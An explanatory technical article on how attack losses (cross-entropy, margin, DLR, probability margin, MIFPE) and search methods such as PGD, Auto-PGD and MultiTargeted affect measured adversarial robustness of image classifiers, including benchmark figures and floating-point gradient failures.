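# Attack losses and added regularising terms in gradient-based adversarial attacks on classifiers

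## What does a gradient-based attack do, and why does it need a loss?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and searches for a slightly altered copy that it labels wrongly. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers run such attacks mostly to measure how robust a classifier is, and a weak attack makes a fragile classifier seem robust. Most of these measurements use gradient-based attacks, which compute, for every pixel at once, which way a change would push the classifier towards an error. That computation needs a smooth function to stand in for error, called the attack loss. Changing the loss, or adding a term to it, can shift the measured robustness of the same model by several percentage points.

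The classifier itself computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, that makes ten logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Exponentiation preserves order, so the logits and the probabilities give the same prediction. Their gradients differ, though, and much of the argument about attack losses is about that difference.

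### The rules of the attack

A threat model specifies how far the attacker may change the picture and how much the attacker knows. The usual limit is the ℓ∞ ball, which lets each pixel value (red, green and blue separately) go up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. With pixel values from 0 to 1, ε is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In ordinary image files, that means eight or four brightness levels out of 255. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted these limits from earlier work, on the assumption that the true label should survive any change within them. They call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient.

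In the standard test, the attacker has white-box access, which means knowing the network's architecture and weights and so being able to compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) acknowledge in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* that real attackers are more like black-box attackers. Evaluators still use white-box attacks because they are a harder test for the classifier.

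### Why the error itself gives nothing to climb

The attacker wants to maximise the 0-1 loss over the ball. This loss is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, so it stays 0 as the pixels of a correctly classified picture change, until the prediction flips and it jumps to 1. Its gradient is zero on the flat parts and does not exist at the jump. Attackers therefore maximise a differentiable substitute, most often cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the true class's probability), which rises smoothly as that probability falls.

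The loss is a substitute for the attack's goal of misclassification, and increasing it can move the attack away from that goal. Suppose a classifier has three classes and is given two altered copies of one picture. For copy A, it gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and each wrong class 0.30. For copy B, it gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The classifier gets A right and B wrong, yet cross-entropy is higher at A (0.92) than at B (0.80). An attack that moved from B to A would therefore increase cross-entropy but undo the misclassification.

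### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to train robust networks and to test them. Since it climbs the loss, "ascent" would be the better name, but the old one has stuck. One step is

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

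where L is the attack loss, ∇L(x) its gradient with respect to the pixel values, α the step size, and Π the projection back into the allowed set.

A run starts at the clean image or, more commonly, at a random point in the ball. A forward pass through the network computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would change if each pixel value alone moved. The attack keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the same amount α, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative. It then projects any value outside its allowed interval back to the nearest end. Suppose a pixel's clean value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and ε is eight levels, so the value may range from 92 to 108. If the random start put it at 105 and α is four levels, a positive gradient moves it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108, while a negative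 gradient moves it to 101. The cycle then repeats, commonly a hundred times.

The step size affects how well the attack works. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the popular recipe of sign steps on cross-entropy with a constant α of about ε/10 was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over a year. Later attacks start with long steps and shorten them. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, reduce α along a cosine curve from 2ε to almost nothing. Because 2ε is the full width of the allowed interval, the first step moves almost every pixel value to one end or the other, and the later, shorter steps make smaller adjustments.

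Auto-PGD (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*) adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at 2ε, and the attack checks its progress at set points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled while the step size stayed the same, the attack halves the step size and resumes from the best point found. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, so part of each move carries over into the next.

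The starting point of a run can determine where it ends, so evaluators often repeat the attack from new random points and count it as successful if any run succeeds. Gowal and colleagues give a toy example with a single input value and three classes, in which only a move to the left can produce an error. A run that starts in the right half moves to the right-hand end, where the classifier is still correct, and stays there. One run therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time. They then drew a million random linear classifiers, which are about the easiest case for an attack, again with three classes and two runs each. The attack succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an adversarial input existed.

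Their general version of PGD takes gradients from the attack loss but uses the 0-1 loss to record success, so a run can stop as soon as the classifier errs. This lets the attack succeed in the example of copies A and B, provided it passes through B.

### What a sign step throws away

A sign step moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far as one with a steep gradient. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared sign steps with raw-gradient steps on a robust CIFAR-10 model. After seven steps, sign steps had pushed 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of their allowed interval, against 59.1% for raw gradients. Sign steps also made the stronger attack, with the model still classifying 43.19% of the pictures correctly, against 44.54% for raw gradients. But raw gradients lowered accuracy further, to 42.88%, when Yang and colleagues kept an unclipped copy of the change and clipped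 it only to evaluate the network. Sign steps therefore seem to do better in ordinary PGD largely because they get pixels to the edge quickly.

Multiplying the loss by a positive constant does not change the path of an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, because every gradient coordinate is scaled by the same factor and keeps its sign. Auto-PGD's rules for halving the step are also unaffected, since they depend only on whether the loss went up. The same holds for any strictly increasing function of the loss. For example, by the formulas that Xie and colleagues give, the gradient of minus the true class's probability is the cross-entropy gradient times that probability, so the two losses give the same sign steps. The exception is when a gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, because its sign is then zero too and the pixel does not move.

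Adding a second term to the loss can change which way a pixel moves. Let the loss be A + λB, and take a pixel where A has slope +0.3 and B has slope −0.1. With λ = 1 the total slope is +0.2 and the pixel goes up; with λ = 5 it is −0.2 and the pixel goes down. The direction depends on the relative weight of A and B, so tripling both would change nothing. Even a very small λ can have a large effect, because B determines the sign wherever A is nearly flat, and the pixel still moves by the full α.

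### Robust accuracy and its direction of error

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, as Croce and colleagues point out, so evaluators report the share that survived a particular attack. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because evaluators can check that an adversarial picture lies within the ball and is misclassified, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. When two attacks on the same model, with the same pictures and the same ε, give different figures, the lower one is therefore the better estimate. Robustness overestimation means reporting too high a figure because the attack missed some adversarial pictures.

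The usual guard against it is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, one searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and one is a black-box random search. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, and it also lists any lower figures that other attacks have reached. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), a benchmark paper, still calls it the field's most widely used standardised benchmark. Running AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model, according to Xie and colleagues. This slowness is one reason people keep trying to improve single attacks and their losses.

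In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 page of the RobustBench leaderboard showed how much a network's measured robust accuracy can depend on the attack. The k-Winners-Take-All defence had a self-reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and thirty restarts of AutoAttack's random search reduced it to 7.40%. MeanSparse, a model near the top of the table, fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. In rare cases, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one small network, RobustBench lists 32.64% under attack and a proven minimum of 32.24%, so no future attack can lower the figure by more than 0.40 points.

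CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 0.1 point is ten images, and MeanSparse's drop of 2.18 points is 218. On the 1,000 ImageNet images that Croce and Hein used, 0.1 point is one image. Chance affects results at this scale. When Yang and colleagues ran seven-step PGD with five random seeds on four CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, the standard deviation was between 0.02 and 0.05 points, or two to five images. A lead of three images on one model is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

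In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final cross-entropy values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima. Three years later, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a difference of 300 images. This need not contradict the conjecture, which concerned the height of the cross-entropy peaks, because a picture can fool the classifier without being at a peak, as copy B did.

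The loss can matter more than the optimiser. Across 43 models, Croce and Hein found that replacing the best fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss. Keeping Auto-PGD and replacing cross-entropy with their own loss lowered it by almost 5.5 points, from 54.00% to 48.53%. Part of that gap comes from models on which cross-entropy fails outright. On one of them, robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under a targeted version of the new loss. On Mądry and colleagues' model, the same two attacks gave results less than half a point apart.

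When a new loss or an added term lowers robust accuracy, the new attack is stronger on the models tested, but the drop alone doesn't show why. An added term might regularise the search by steering it away from poor regions early on. It might keep gradients large enough for the computer to represent. Or it might simply amount to a different loss that would have worked as well on its own.

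## How do the standard attack losses differ?

The loss determines whether an attack lowers the true class's score, raises a wrong class's score, or does both, and whether it works on one wrong class or many at once. Five losses cover most of the literature, and all are short formulas in the logits or softmax probabilities.

### What each loss pushes up and down

Let t be the true class, m the wrong class with the highest logit, and z₁ and z₃ the largest and third-largest logits. While the classifier is right, m is the runner-up. The gradient of each loss with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of the logit gradients ∇zᵢ. The attack pushes up logits with positive weights and pushes down those with negative weights. The weights sum to zero because all five losses depend only on differences between logits.

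| Loss | Formula | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (CE) | −log pₜ | −(1 − pₜ)∇zₜ + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ over all wrong classes i |
| Targeted CE | log pₘ | (1 − pₘ)∇zₘ − Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ over all classes i except m |
| Margin | zₘ − zₜ | ∇zₘ − ∇zₜ |
| DLR | (zₘ − zₜ) / (z₁ − z₃) | [(zₜ − z₃)∇zₘ − (zₘ − z₃)∇zₜ − (zₜ − zₘ)∇z₃] / (zₜ − z₃)², while the classifier is right |
| Probability margin | pₘ − pₜ | pₘ(1 + pₜ − pₘ)∇zₘ − pₜ(1 − pₜ + pₘ)∇zₜ + (pₜ − pₘ) Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ over the remaining classes i |

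Cross-entropy pushes the true class down and pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its probability. Targeted cross-entropy pushes one wrong class up and every other class down. In many attacks the evaluator fixes this target class in advance, but Xie and colleagues, whose list of losses the table follows, use whichever wrong class currently scores highest.

The margin loss uses only two logits. It goes back to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), in which Carlini and Wagner tried several losses and, according to Antoniou and colleagues, got their best results with this one. Croce and Hein later divided the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The division brings a third class into the gradient and pushes that class's logit down. Xie and colleagues proposed the probability margin loss, which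 replaces the two logits with the corresponding probabilities. Every class then has some influence again, because every logit appears in the softmax denominator.

For example, a classifier with three classes might output logits (3, 2, 1), where the first class is the true one. Its probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The next table gives the value of each loss, the weight on each class in its gradient, and its value at the doubled logits (6, 4, 2).

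| Loss | Value at (3, 2, 1) | Weight on true class | Weight on second class | Weight on third class | Value at (6, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 0.408 | −0.33 | +0.24 | +0.09 | 0.143 |
| Targeted CE | −1.408 | −0.67 | +0.76 | −0.09 | −2.143 |
| Margin | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Probability margin | −0.42 | −0.39 | +0.35 | +0.04 | −0.75 |

The five losses differ mainly in how they treat classes other than the true class and the second. All five lower the true class's logit and raise the second's. Cross-entropy and the probability margin also raise the third class's logit, targeted cross-entropy and DLR lower it, and the margin loss does not depend on it. With only two classes, DLR would be undefined and the other four would all be increasing functions of zₘ − zₜ, so an attack with sign steps would follow the same path with any of those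 four.

### Two identities

Two of the five losses turn out to be combinations of two others. Add the two cross-entropies and the softmax denominator cancels:

−log pₜ + log pₘ = log(pₘ / pₜ) = zₘ − zₜ

The margin loss is therefore the sum of untargeted and targeted cross-entropy. The values in the table match this: 0.408 − 1.408 = −1, and the weights in the first two rows add up to those in the third.

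The probability margin needs one more fact, which is that the gradient of any probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

∇(pₘ − pₜ) = pₘ∇log pₘ − pₜ∇log pₜ = pₜ × (gradient of CE) + pₘ × (gradient of targeted CE)

So the probability margin uses the same two components as the margin loss, but with weights that change during the attack. Xie and colleagues derive both identities and argue that the changing weights combine the strengths of the two cross-entropies. They say that untargeted cross-entropy explores many wrong classes but has difficulty concentrating on one, while targeted cross-entropy concentrates on the leading wrong class at the expense of the others.

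When the classifier is confident, the two terms in the second identity contribute about equally to the gradient with respect to the leading wrong class's logit. Although pₜ is then close to 1 and pₘ close to 0, the cross-entropy gradient is also small, so the probability margin is not nearly pure cross-entropy.

A better comparison is how hard each loss pushes a trailing wrong class relative to the leading one. For cross-entropy this ratio is pᵢ/pₘ. The probability margin multiplies this ratio by d/(1 + d), where d = pₜ − pₘ is the true class's lead. That factor is 0.30 in the example and always below one half while the classifier is right. It falls to zero as the leading wrong class catches up with the true class, where the gradient has exactly the same direction as that of the margin loss, and it turns negative once the classifier errs. By this measure, while the classifier is right, the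 probability margin lies between cross-entropy and the margin loss and is always closer to the margin loss.

Xie and colleagues call this damping of the trailing classes a regularisation effect, although their loss has no added term. The effect comes entirely from measuring the margin in probabilities.

### What rescaling the logits changes

Doubling a classifier's logits changes neither its predictions nor its robustness. Of the five losses, only DLR keeps its value, as Croce and Hein intended. The margin loss doubles, but this doesn't change the path of an attack that uses sign steps.

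Doubling the logits changes the path an attack takes with cross-entropy. At logits of (3, 2, 1), the loss gradient on the second class's logit is 2.7 times that on the third's, and at (6, 4, 2) it is 7.4 times. If the logits are large enough, floating-point rounding also sets the gradient to zero.

DLR's invariance to rescaling gives it only a limited advantage over the margin loss, since Croce and Hein say only that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide the margin loss's gradient. The more important difference is that when the true class is far ahead, most of DLR's downward push falls on the third-ranked class. At logits (10, 2, 1), it pushes that class down eight times as hard as the true class. The balance shifts towards the true class as the runner-up catches up, and at a tie DLR's gradient has the same direction as the margin loss's. Croce and Hein say the denominator favours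 points where the top two classes are close together and the third is behind them.

DLR had a modest advantage in their own comparison. Across 43 models, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On single models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better, so they concluded that the two were comparable but that DLR's failures were less severe. Several of the 43 models were defences that turned out to be very weak. On the stronger models that Xie and colleagues attacked with ordinary PGD, the margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on 28 of 29, usually by a fraction of a point. DLR seems safer on unusual models but not stronger in general.

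### When the highest loss is not an error

An attack can fail on a vulnerable image in two ways, which need different remedies. The loss may be highest at a point that the classifier still gets right, so even a perfect search would fail, or it may be highest at a misclassified point that the search never reaches.

Cross-entropy can have a misleading maximum. In the example of copies A and B, it is higher at the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), which give a correct classification, than at (0.45, 0.55, 0), which give an error. The margin loss ranks the two correctly (−0.29 and +0.20), as does the probability margin (−0.10 and +0.10). Ties aside, the margin loss, DLR and the probability margin are positive exactly when the classifier errs. Each of these three losses therefore reaches its maximum at an adversarial picture if the ball contains any.

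Targeted cross-entropy has the opposite weakness. It is higher for the correct classification (0.52, 0.48, 0), at −0.73, than for the error (0.30, 0.36, 0.34), at −1.02. Untargeted cross-entropy orders this pair correctly, and targeted cross-entropy orders the earlier pair correctly. Either loss can rank a correct classification above an error, but their sum, the margin loss, cannot.

The range of cross-entropy values for which the classifier could be either right or wrong grows with the number of classes. A value below log 2, or 0.69, means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the classifier must be right. With K classes, a value above log K means that the true class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher one and the classifier must be wrong. Either outcome is possible for values in between, which run from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and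 from 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand.

Cross-entropy can be higher for a correct output than for a wrong one. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example with two outputs. The first is spread almost evenly over all K classes, with the true class barely ahead. The second is split almost evenly between the true class and a wrong one, with the wrong one barely ahead. For a thousand classes, cross-entropy is about 6.9 for the first output, which is correct, and 0.7 for the second, which is an error. A small experiment in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) fits the general point that cross-entropy does not reliably track errors. It found similar average cross-entropy curves under PGD in adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies.

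However, an attacker can only reach outputs that some allowed change to the input produces. Robey and colleagues therefore also construct a complete example, with a classifier, an input and a limit on the change. The input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the linear classifier has logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for its three classes. At the clean input (0, −1), the logits are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is the true one. The attacker may move the input by a straight-line distance of up to 0.8.

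Raising x₂ lowers the true class's logit. Changing x₁ raises one wrong class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, so at x₁ = 0 the two effects on cross-entropy cancel. Cross-entropy is highest straight up, at (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier is still correct. An attack that maximises the third class's logit minus the true class's moves diagonally, to about (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are roughly (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the classifier predicts the third class. Cross-entropy is 0.92 at this misclassified point, lower than the 0.97 at (0, −0.2).

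The round limit matters in this example. Under an ℓ∞ limit of the same size, the attacker could move both coordinates by the full 0.8, and cross-entropy would be highest at a corner where the classifier errs. But the problem can also occur without a round limit. Take a single pixel value x between −1 and 1, with a true-class logit of 0 and wrong-class logits of 0.25x − 0.05 and −2.35x − 2.65. The classifier is right at x = 0. Cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 0.91 at x = −1, where both wrong-class logits are −0.3 and the classifier is still right. At x = 1, the classifier errs because one wrong-class logit is 0.2, but cross-entropy is only 0.80.

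These constructions prove that the misleading maximum is possible, but they don't show how often it occurs in trained networks. Even where it occurs, an attack that checks for an error at every step can succeed before reaching it. Robey and colleagues argue that common attacks overestimate robustness because of the mismatch between cross-entropy and error. In one of their tests, on a network trained against PGD, 40 steps of PGD left a robust accuracy of 45.91%, while 10 steps of their own attack left 43.64%. However, their attack runs separately for each of the nine wrong classes, so it computed 90 gradients per picture, compared with PGD's 40. Separate runs also help with the search itself, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the better objective.

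### When the search misses the maximum

The margin loss is highest at the input the attack should find, but PGD can still miss that input. The loss is the largest of the logit differences zⱼ − zₜ, one for each wrong class j, and its gradient follows whichever difference is largest at the current point. For a linear classifier, each difference is linear in the input, but the largest of them can form a valley, and an attack that starts on the wrong side of the valley moves away from the maximum. This happens in a toy example by Gowal and colleagues, where runs that start in the right half of an interval get stuck at the end where the input is still classified correctly.

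Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, gives each wrong class its own run. With ten classes there are nine runs, and each maximises a single difference zⱼ − zₜ throughout, even when another wrong class has a higher logit. The attack succeeds if any run makes the classifier err. With 1,000 classes, the 999 runs take a lot of compute, so the evaluator can restrict the attack to the few wrong classes with the highest logits.

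One run per wrong class is guaranteed to find the best possible attack if the classifier is linear and the set of allowed inputs is convex, as the ℓ∞ ball is. The maximum of the margin loss is also the maximum of one of the logit differences between a wrong class and the true class, and gradient ascent on a linear function over a convex set cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. The same holds for a neural network that is linear throughout the ball around the image.

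In the experiment with a million random linear classifiers of three classes, ordinary PGD with two random starts always succeeded when both wrong classes could produce an error, but succeeded in only 92.39% of cases where just one could. MultiTargeted always succeeded. A more robust classifier tends to have fewer wrong classes that an attack can reach, so ordinary PGD is least reliable on the models that evaluators most want to measure.

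Robey and colleagues prove a result about the same set of differences that does not require linearity. If the largest value of zⱼ − zₜ over all wrong classes and all allowed changes is positive, the attacker has an adversarial picture; otherwise none exists. They present this as an extension of Gowal and colleagues' theorem from linear functions to arbitrary networks. However, their proposition rules out a misleading maximum only on the assumption that the attacker has found the maximum. Gowal and colleagues' theorem guarantees that gradient ascent will find it, but this guarantee requires linearity.

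How far real networks meet the condition has to be tested, and the results vary with the model. Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted the same number of gradient computations, and tuned ordinary PGD for each model. Robust accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 44.51% under ordinary PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted. On a second CIFAR-10 network, it was 53.70% and 53.07%. Adding random starts to ordinary PGD hardly helped, which suggests that for some images nearly every start leads to the wrong place.

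On three ImageNet networks, MultiTargeted was stronger than ordinary PGD once it targeted at least the two highest-scoring wrong classes. A network with extra denoising layers looked more robust than its standard counterpart under ordinary PGD, but the two looked equally robust under MultiTargeted.

On MNIST the order reversed, with 88.21% for ordinary PGD and 88.43% for MultiTargeted. To explain this, Gowal and colleagues measured how much the logit gradients varied within the ball. They found that the large MNIST network was far from linear, so varying the starting point helped more than varying the target. MultiTargeted did better on a smaller MNIST network that was closer to linear, and the CIFAR-10 networks, where it had also done well, were close to linear too. This is good evidence that the mechanism behind the guarantee also produces the gains in practice.

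Later attacks kept the idea of one run per wrong class. Croce and Hein put a targeted version of DLR into AutoAttack. For a target class k it is

(zₖ − zₜ) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

The denominator was changed because the original fails when the target is the third-ranked class. The numerator and denominator are then equal apart from the sign, so the loss is constant at −1 and its gradient is zero.

With separate runs, the exact loss seems to matter much less. Robey and colleagues' attack maximises the plain logit differences with a standard optimiser. They ran it for 30 steps on nine strong CIFAR-10 models, and it came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack in about a fifth of the time on average. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, also run for 30 steps, matched their attack or beat it by up to 0.13 points on all nine models.

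### The losses on the same models

Xie and colleagues compared attacks that differ only in their loss, whereas most comparisons change several things at once. They attacked 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Each attack ran for 100 steps using cross-entropy, DLR, the margin loss or the probability margin, first with PGD and then with Auto-PGD. They used the usual perturbation limits, and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, had the same limit as CIFAR-10.

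The probability margin gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model with both optimisers. Its lead over the best of the other three losses ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points. The averages were:

| Test set | Classes | Models | Average lead with PGD | Average lead with Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 11 | 1.31 | 1.22 |

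Xie and colleagues published the paper at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2025, and the March 2025 revision did not change the accuracies. The paper misstates two of its leads for CIFAR-100 under PGD, printing 0.12 and 0.31 where the accuracies beside them differ by 0.88 and 0.69.

The smallest lead, 0.03 points, amounts to three CIFAR-10 images and could be chance. The ImageNet leads are far too large and consistent to be chance. The margin loss and the probability margin both reach their maximum at a misclassified input whenever one exists, so any advantage of one over the other must come from the search. Changing the optimiser made little difference. With the probability margin, PGD and Auto-PGD never differed by more than 0.27 points.

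The lead grows with the number of classes, as expected if it comes from the treatment of trailing classes. The ImageNet models also differ from the others in architecture, image size and limit, so comparisons with them do not isolate the effect of class count. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a better comparison because five networks appear in both lists with the same architecture and source paper. The lead was larger on CIFAR-100 in all five pairs and with both optimisers, although some of the differences amount to only a few images.

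The ranking of the other losses varied between test sets. With Auto-PGD, the margin loss beat cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR models, by 0.80 to 5.31 points, but cross-entropy beat the margin loss on 6 of the 11 ImageNet models. Antoniou and colleagues had already concluded from earlier results that no single loss was best everywhere. The probability margin's success in every comparison is therefore notable. It is also consistent with the algebra, since a loss that lies between two others might well do better than both when neither is reliably stronger.

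The probability margin beat three other losses, but it still misses some errors. On each of the 29 models, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 0.63 to 1.43 points more than PGD with the probability margin, though it used many more steps. Xie and colleagues' full Probability Margin Attack, which runs the loss in stages, closes most of that gap. Two other methods in their paper, neither of which uses the probability margin, beat PGD with the plain probability margin on 28 of the 29 models. One switches between losses during the run, and the other uses a loss designed to reduce floating-point error.

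## Do attacks fail because their gradients are numerically poor?

Attacks compute gradients with limited numerical precision. Some researchers argue that this is a main reason why attacks miss adversarial images. In their view, cross-entropy would work well enough in exact arithmetic, but the computed gradient is inaccurate or zero. This is certainly true of some classifiers, but it is much less clear that it explains the gains of a few points on ordinary robust models.

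### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The cross-entropy gradient weights the true class by −(1 − pₜ) and each wrong class by pᵢ, and all these weights approach zero as the true class's probability pₜ approaches 1. If the true class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the runner-up's weight is at most about e^−Δ, which is 0.007 for Δ = 5 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for Δ = 100.

Small weights do not harm a sign step until they underflow, which means they become too small for the number format and the computer stores zero instead. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the critical gap at about 16.6 in half precision (16 bits per number), 103 in single precision (32 bits) and 744 in double precision (64 bits). These are the gaps at which e^−Δ reaches the smallest positive number that each format can hold. Beyond them, the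 computed pₜ is exactly 1, every weight is zero and the attack never changes the picture, so the measured robust accuracy equals the classifier's clean accuracy. Some pixels can lose their gradient at smaller gaps, because the backward pass multiplies the weights by other small numbers.

Croce and Hein noted in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that enlarging the logits can stop PGD altogether. A year later, they showed that shrinking the logits can help PGD, using a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets. The original model's gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. Yu and Xu later found that most of this defence's logit gaps were in the thousands.

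*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, reproduces the failure on a network trained with defensive distillation, which makes the softmax output extremely confident. The network still classified all three test digits correctly after 200 steps of PGD with a cross-entropy loss, but misclassified all three when the loss was a difference of logits. Adversarial digits made for the "teacher" network that had supplied the training labels also fooled the distilled network every time.

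### Two classes as a clean test

With only two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss give the same sign steps, so if an attack succeeds with one and fails with the other, the likely cause is the computer's arithmetic. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, although they did not design it for this purpose. They attacked classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a US ballot paper is filled in or blank.

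One of Mahmood and colleagues' networks, a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, gave a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles tested. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 100% even at ε = 255/255. At that limit the attacker can replace the image with any other, so the true robust accuracy of a classifier that can give both answers is zero. Auto-PGD with the margin loss reached zero. They call this loss a modified DLR, but their modification removes the denominator, which leaves the margin loss. On a linear classifier whose gradient never vanished, the two losses gave identical robust accuracies at every ε tested.

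Another network, a VGG-16, had a robust accuracy of 0% under a cross-entropy attack at ε = 64/255 but 45.3% at ε = 255/255. A larger perturbation limit cannot make a classifier more robust, so a rise like this is a warning that the attack has failed.

Mahmood and colleagues also worked through one image by hand. Its logits were 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of 97.8, and they report that the smaller probability underflowed to zero, although the gap is slightly below Yu and Xu's threshold of 103. The probability, about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, is so small that single precision can represent it only with fewer digits, and some processors round such numbers to zero. On those processors, the threshold would be about 87.

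None of these networks had a defence. Ordinary training on an easy task had made them so confident that their gradients vanished. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, had similar trouble with newly trained ballot classifiers. After extensive tuning, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy still left one vision transformer with a robust accuracy of 1.7% (17 of 1,000 bubbles) at ε = 255/255. Switching to the two-class margin loss reduced this to 0%. They did not report whether the gradients had vanished, so this case is weaker evidence for a numerical cause than the ResNet-20 case.

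### From underflow to rounding error

Underflow cannot explain why cross-entropy does badly on most robust models, because their logit gaps are too small. Yu and Xu found no gap above 10 on a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. On a model with the hypersphere embedding defence, nearly all gaps were below about 0.8. Cross-entropy still overestimated the robustness of both models. In the slides for their conference talk, Yu and Xu wrote that underflow "can not explain all cases" and then discussed rounding error.

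Rounding error arises because a computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits: about 3 in half precision, 7 in single and 16 in double. Yu and Xu argue that the resulting relative error, meaning the error as a fraction of the true gradient, depends on the logit gap and is smallest when the gap is about 1. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), therefore rescales the logits before the softmax:

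MIFPE(z, t) = CE(T · z / Δ, t)

At each step, the attack measures the gap Δ between the two largest logits, divides all the logits by Δ and multiplies them by T. It then computes cross-entropy on the scaled logits. With T = 1, the gap after scaling is always 1. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it differentiates. Otherwise the division would cancel any change in the gap, and with two classes the gradient would be zero.

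Yu and Xu compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. MIFPE gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 40 models in their main comparison. These four CIFAR-10 models show how varied the gains were:

| Defence | Logit gaps | CE | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | mostly in the thousands | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
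| Hypersphere embedding | below about 0.8 | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES | up to 10 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Fast adversarial training | not reported | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |

The margin loss involves no exponentials that could underflow. On neural level sets, it does as well as MIFPE, so avoiding underflow is enough to match MIFPE there. On the other three models, MIFPE beats the margin loss by 0.72 to 2.24 points, and this advantage needs a different explanation.

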